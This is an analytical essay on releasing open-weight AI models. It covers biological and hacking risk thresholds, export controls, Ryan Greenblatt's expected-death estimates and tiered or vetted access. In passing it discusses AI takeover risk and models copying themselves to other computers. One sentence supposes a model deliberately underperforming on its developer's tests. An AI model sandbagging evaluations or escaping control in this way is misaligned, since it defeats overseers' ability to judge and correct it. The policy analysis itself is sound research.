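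Moonshot doesn't appear to have done anything similar for biology. Neither the Reuters story nor Maier's summary of the announcement mentions a biological test or any removal of biological data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had some of the best biology scores of any open model. The new model therefore probably kept most of Kimi K3's knowledge of biology.

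Moonshot's promise is also weaker than it sounds, because it would restrict the company only if it took the lead. Until then, Moonshot can keep the promise however dangerous its models become, as long as another company's closed model is more dangerous. Moonshot said that closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. But those models have filters and monitoring, and publishing a slightly weaker model without these safeguards could give attackers much more capability than they had before.

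Both companies worried about hacking, but neither publicly held anything back over biology, for reasons that are not obvious. One likely reason is that governments had just measured and publicised the danger of hacking. Hacking tests also produce clearer results, because a model either breaks into the system or doesn't.

### What governments have done

The US has mostly not restricted open-weight models. In July 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor them and prepare to act, but not to restrict them yet, because it thought there was too little evidence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most computing-intensive closed models and exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models.

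The strongest American action so far targeted a closed developer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. About six weeks later, people all over the world could download Kimi K3. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities also leaves out open models.

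Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. The US could require American companies to get a licence before publishing weights. It can't require this of Chinese developers such as Moonshot, but it can restrict the chips they buy.

It could also try to limit distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. If he is right, the open-weight lag is so short partly because closed developers sell access to their models, and tighter access would lengthen the lag.

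China's position is changing. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source but warned about AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China. In October China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week later. Moonshot must have begun removing the data well before that, though it may have anticipated the rules.

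Reuters describes the draft controls as concerning hacking, not biology. Their effect on open weights would depend on whether a general model that is good at finding vulnerabilities counts as a restricted tool. If it does, posting its weights publicly online would presumably count as exporting them, and China could end the release of its strongest open models even if the controls don't mention open weights.

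The European Union's written rules for open-weight developers are the most demanding. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must then test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack, but the law doesn't forbid them to publish the weights.

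Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text, so a model with about 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would pass the limit of 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot very probably used more than that, since Reflection trained the much smaller Beam on 23.8 trillion. Beam's initial training used only a third of the limit, although later stages may have taken it over. Yet Beam had the best score of the 13 models on human pathogens. The amount of computing is evidently a poor guide to what a model knows about biology, which is a good reason for regulators to use standard biological tests, as *BioTIER* suggests.

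### Who still publishes

At most, the biological threshold has stopped open release only by developers who adopted it as an absolute rule, and even for them its effect is hard to judge. Anthropic kept its models' weights private long before it treated any of them as dangerous, and it would probably have kept Claude Opus 4 closed for commercial reasons. OpenAI is a better example of the threshold's influence, because it wanted to publish gpt-oss and first checked that the model was below its High threshold.

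A developer can also adopt a safety framework that hardly restricts publication. Reflection has one, and it rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as not materially expanding the threat compared with similar open-weight models. So the rating depends on what Moonshot, Z.ai and others have already published. Each time they release a stronger model, Reflection can publish a stronger one too and still call the risk Limited. OpenAI's researchers warned about this gradual increase when they tested gpt-oss.

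As a result, the supply of open models has shifted towards companies that never adopted an absolute threshold. Eight of the 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison come from four Chinese developers: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

American developers who withhold a model over biological risk prevent less harm than they might hope, because attackers can use a Chinese model that is only months behind. They also give up influence over how open models behave. Of the open models SecureBio tested, gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate, and Beam's was higher still in Reflection's version of the test. If cautious developers stop releasing open models, the remaining ones will probably refuse less often.

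Open models still offer an alternative to the closed American companies, but a narrower one than the early advocates of open weights had in mind. Kimi K3.1 Pro placed first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by their performance on real users' tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so few organisations can run it. Those few still depend on a handful of companies under one government for the next version. The Wire China suggests that limits on open weights may now be necessary in China as well.

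The fourth premise could therefore still come true, but if open release does stop before models can shift economic power, hacking is more likely than biology to be the reason. If an open model takes four months to a year to match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates High in self-improvement, that will happen between March and November 2027, and a monopoly on such models would by then be worth worrying about. But OpenAI's models reached its Critical level for hacking first. Moonshot and Z.ai have both shown that they will delay or weaken a model over hacking, and China's draft controls also suggest that hacking could limit open release.

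## Weighing expected deaths against the benefits of open release

A biological threshold measures danger but not what people lose when a developer keeps a model's weights private. A developer that bases its decision only on the threshold is therefore assuming that no benefit could outweigh the risk. Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the risks against the benefits in June 2025.

### A hundred thousand deaths a year

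In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published such models and the closed ones had good safeguards. This is an average over possible outcomes, with no deaths in most years and millions in a very few.

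Greenblatt estimates that Covid killed around 30 million people, and he thinks open models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths, less than a third of his total of 100,000. To reach that total, the chance would have to rise by about a third of a percentage point, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. A rise of 0.2 points and an average of 50 million deaths would also give 100,000.

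He gives reasons to expect a deadlier tail. Pandemic death tolls vary enormously, and one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as seems to happen with mass shootings. But he doesn't say how much either adds, so the 100,000 is only a rough guide to the scale.

Greenblatt then values each death at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so open weights would have to raise it by about 0.1% to 1% to offset this cost. That increase would have to come from openness itself, because people could still use the same model over the internet if its developer kept the weights private.

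He doubts the gain is that large. He is probably right about the top of the range, but the bottom is less clear. Özcan and colleagues cite a study estimating that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national output in the long run. If open models had a twentieth of that effect, their contribution would reach 0.1%. But the comparison favors open models, because closed models can replace open ones more easily than most commercial software can replace free software.

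### Other estimates of the danger

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a more explicit model of one kind of attack, in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. The model combines the number of people able to make a known virus, the fraction who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

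Righetti supposes that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. Since he assumes that one attack in five causes an epidemic, the higher figure amounts to about one capable attacker worldwide every 19 years.

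He puts the extra deaths at 12,000 a year, about an eighth of Greenblatt's figure. He expects a much larger rise in the chance of an epidemic than Greenblatt does, but his total is lower mainly because he assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, not 30 million. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, he thinks the extra deaths would reach 50,000 a year.

Six experts and five successful forecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave slightly lower figures than his, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's range for total deaths in the first scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so he and Greenblatt don't really contradict each other.

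Surveys have produced similar estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills over 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

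Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before they learned the results of the Boston laboratory trial, and 65 of them again afterwards. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

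The following table applies both assumptions about severity to each estimate:

| Estimate | Rise in yearly chance, in percentage points | Extra deaths a year if an epidemic kills 2.5 million | If it kills 30 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt's minimum | 0.1 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| Parry and colleagues, if AI makes novices five times as successful | 0.4 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Righetti, if an extra 10% of science graduates can make influenza | 0.9 | 22,500 | 270,000 |
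| Williams and colleagues, if half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.95 | 23,750 | 285,000 |

The figure in Righetti's row is higher than the 12,000 he published, probably because he reports the median of many simulations. A few terrible outcomes pull the mean above the median, and the mean is the right measure of expected deaths.

These estimates are not very reliable. The experts in the first survey put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test, but only 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, which would be far more alarming. Still, the estimates suggest that Greenblatt's figure is reasonable for models that give amateurs this much help, which the 2025 models probably didn't.

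Greenblatt also compares a world with such open models to one without them, so his figure overstates the risk that one more release adds if people can already download an equally dangerous model.

### Why Greenblatt would still accept the deaths

Greenblatt's main worry is that much more powerful AI systems will escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes linked to AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. That is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, roughly 16,000 times his yearly figure for open models. If a year of open release reduced those later deaths by one part in 16,000, it would prevent about as many expected deaths as it caused.

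He doesn't do this calculation, but it helps explain how he can be unsure about the benefits and still think they are probably larger. The conclusion also depends less on his pessimism than one might expect. Someone who thought these later dangers were a hundred times smaller would need open weights to reduce them by about 0.6%, which isn't absurd to hope for.

Greenblatt expects the reduction to come mostly from safety research outside the AI companies. Researchers who have the weights can retrain a model however they like, study a version that doesn't refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. He also thinks open models make the public more aware of what AI can do, which would lower the risk that a few people use AI to carry out a coup. His calculation accounts for concentrated power mainly through this effect on public awareness, rather than through people having their own models.

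The same large numbers can also weaken his argument. He concedes that open models may help outside researchers make AI more capable, which could bring the larger dangers closer. If open weights increased those dangers by a net one part in 16,000, the expected deaths would double. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether open weights reduce or increase the later dangers overall, and he admits that he hasn't fully justified his answer.

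This uncertainty is one reason he doesn't campaign for open release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively and unilaterally, at least unless an impartial body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. But he advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against open release either. He would rather they pressed companies to keep their promises and be honest about how dangerous their models are.

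In the meantime, he thinks developers of open models should at least filter virology out of the training data, which might cut the risk to a half or a third of its current level. He thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk. If screening prevented 60% of the deaths and filtering halved the rest, his estimate of 100,000 expected deaths would fall to 20,000.

Greenblatt would end open release later, once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. He would also end it once models can copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. He thinks biological risk also becomes much more serious once models can speed up the development of new weapons, but he is less certain that this should end open release.

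Greenblatt would allow open release past the biological threshold and stop it roughly where models become relevant to power. Cautious developers now act in the opposite order, since their biological thresholds restrict release first. Under Greenblatt's approach, anyone who wants open weights as a check on power would lose them just when a monopoly began to matter.

METR's central estimate implies that AI alone was making Anthropic's models improve about 1.8 times as fast by October 2026. Greenblatt's threshold of 1.5 uses a slightly different measure, but open models only a few months behind could plausibly reach it in 2027.

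### Researchers, attackers and precedents

Readers of Greenblatt's post challenged both sides of his calculation. One replied that outside safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the largest ones closed with little loss to research, until the small ones became dangerous too. Filtering biology out of small models would also be cheaper, because customers who want the best performance buy the large ones anyway.

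This is a serious objection, because safety research is the main benefit in Greenblatt's calculation. Greenblatt answered that people use models with 70 billion parameters, which can come close to the frontier, and would use larger ones as the tools improved. The strongest open models have since grown much larger, and few university groups could run Kimi K3, let alone retrain it.

Another reader doubted that many people want to commit such attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier once held a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply, and people thought of plenty, but real terrorists rarely seem to try such ideas. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential attackers, but said that even a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify his low probabilities.

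The number of attackers is also a weak point in Righetti's model. He assumes that about six in a hundred million capable science graduates would try to make a virus each year, but there are almost no past cases to check this against. If one in a million tried and about 10% of graduates could succeed in the laboratory, his model would give more than 100,000 deaths a year, about the same as Greenblatt's estimate. The expected death toll therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes such attacks more attractive as well as easier.

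Some people oppose even early releases that would do little harm, because they hope that refusing now will make it easier to refuse when models are more dangerous. Greenblatt doesn't find this convincing, because it means having a big fight over something that may not matter much. Another reader thought it was still worth warning people early, because those who did so would be more credible after a disaster. The events of 2026 give Greenblatt some support. Z.ai and Moonshot had both released strong models openly, but still delayed or weakened later ones because of concerns about hacking.

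A more worrying objection applies to his later threshold, which would keep releases open until models can speed up AI research. That policy needs reliable tests of this ability, and those tests are getting harder to make. A model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, and the developer might then release it without knowing what it could do.

### Keeping the weights and widening access

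A developer could keep its biological threshold and still give outside researchers nearly everything they want from the weights by letting vetted researchers retrain the model on the developer's servers, use a version without refusals and study the model's internal workings. Greenblatt says that better access of this kind would make the benefits of open weights substantially lower, so this position answers his case with a premise he accepts. If it worked, it would provide most of the safety research without the deaths expected from open release.

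Righetti also prefers targeted measures. He thinks the risk calls for "action, but not overreaction", and lists controlled access among the measures that could reduce it while preserving most of the benefits for science. He compares this to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, safeguards would cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to its original level. But this estimate combined closed weights and protection against jailbreaks with a legal duty on DNA companies to screen their customers and orders, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from closing the weights. If Greenblatt is right that screening could remove most of the risk, closing the weights may matter less than the total reduction suggests.

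Vetted access also lets the developer decide who studies its model and what they may publish. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic in 2026, yet the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers who download the weights don't need anyone's permission. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Artzi (2026) calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own.

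Vetted access does even less to distribute power, because either the developer or a government can withdraw it. In June 2026 a single American directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Keeping the threshold and widening vetted access therefore works well for people who want open weights for research, but it does almost nothing for people who want them as protection against the companies.

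### Release by tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a defined danger level but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it. For other purposes, people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them its weights.

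In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest limiting some weights to approved uses. Medicine already has similar controls. UK Biobank, which holds health data, and dbGaP, an American database that links genes to disease, give access only to approved researchers who meet security standards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also want common standards, because OpenAI judged gpt-oss against other companies' models, a baseline that shifts as those models change, and because DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

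The best argument for tiers is that they allow different decisions for different groups. A hundred universities could hold a dangerous model and study it without the developer watching, while the public used a weaker version. If governments, hospitals and public research bodies could also qualify, tiers would spread control more widely than vetted access does.

But model weights differ from medical records because a single leak turns a restricted release into an open one, and nobody can reverse it. If 200 organisations hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With 20 organisations it is still about 18%. A restricted tier is probably safe only if few organisations belong to it, which limits how much power it can spread, or if a leak a year later would no longer matter much.

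Özcan and colleagues also admit that some models may become too dangerous for any safe tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them", and they accept this as the natural result of a sound policy. Tiers therefore postpone the problem of concentrated power, and the models excluded from every tier may be the ones that give their owners the most power.

### Whether a lagging model checks anyone's power

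Others want to keep models open because they think concentrated control is the larger danger. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying the dangers of closed systems controlling what everybody reads and sees were "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from open ones. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Artzi thinks a variety of models would reduce such concentration and guard against everyone thinking the same way.

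The strongest version of the argument resembles Greenblatt's, with human domination in place of AI takeover. An epidemic would be terrible, but people would recover from it and improve their defences. A small group with sole control of the most capable AI might keep its power indefinitely, and later generations would have no way to correct the mistake. Even a small reduction in that risk might be worth thousands of expected deaths a year.

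Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models that only they possess, while chip sellers benefit when there are as many models as possible. Artzi makes much the same complaint about both sides. These commercial interests are a reason to distrust the enthusiasm on either side, but they don't show whether an open model months behind the frontier can check anyone's power.

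Open release can check a supplier's power over its customers. If a company raises its prices sharply or cuts off a customer when the best open model is six months behind, the customer can switch to that model and lose six months of progress. The company can therefore charge a premium only for its six-month lead. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already face cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers can run and adapt themselves. Open models would also help a country that lost access to American models, provided it had enough chips.

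A lagging model is a much weaker check on a company that uses its best model to build the next one. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), written by an employee of a company that serves open models, argues that these models aren't about to improve themselves. It says the leading companies' internal models are far ahead in AI research, the gap is probably widening, and other developers lack the computing power to catch up. It offers this as reassurance that open models aren't the main danger. But if open models can't start a runaway acceleration, they also can't do much to balance a company that has.

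In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) says the gap is narrowing. Both claims can be true, because Hedlin is discussing models that companies have released and danielms is discussing the ones they use internally. If an open model is six months behind the best public model, and the developer used that public model internally for three months before releasing it, the real lag is nine months. Faster progress makes each of those months matter more.

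In security, the value of a lagging open model depends on the attacker. Microsoft's open letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. An open model may be good enough against criminals who use the same one, but it would be a poor defence against a government with a stronger private model. According to 4o4-ai, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure "is not a tenable equilibrium". But he accepts that models' hacking abilities may eventually make them too dangerous to release openly.

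In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He considers it irrelevant whether that government publishes the weights. Open weights help least against this danger, because having an older model at home would not protect the people living under that government.

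Open models also depend on some of the powers they are supposed to check. Artzi points out that volunteers can work on ordinary open-source software, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and energy needed to train a model. If Chinese developers have relied on distillation, the closed companies have paid part of that cost. Webster thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness with control. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, which would reduce the world's dependence on China's decision. But American developers with a strict biological threshold couldn't publish their strongest models unless they found a way to keep those models below it.

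Open release therefore checks power most effectively where the benefit is mainly economic. Lower prices and more choice are worth having, but they are part of the gain in output that Greenblatt doubts is large enough to justify the deaths. Preventing permanent domination could justify accepting many more expected deaths, but a model many months behind the frontier, in the hands of people with few chips, would probably do little to prevent it. Open weights would be most valuable between these two cases, as insurance against a company or government that has a strong lead but can still be resisted. A model that knew no virology would serve that purpose almost as well, so developers have good reason to find out whether data filtering works on models near the frontier.
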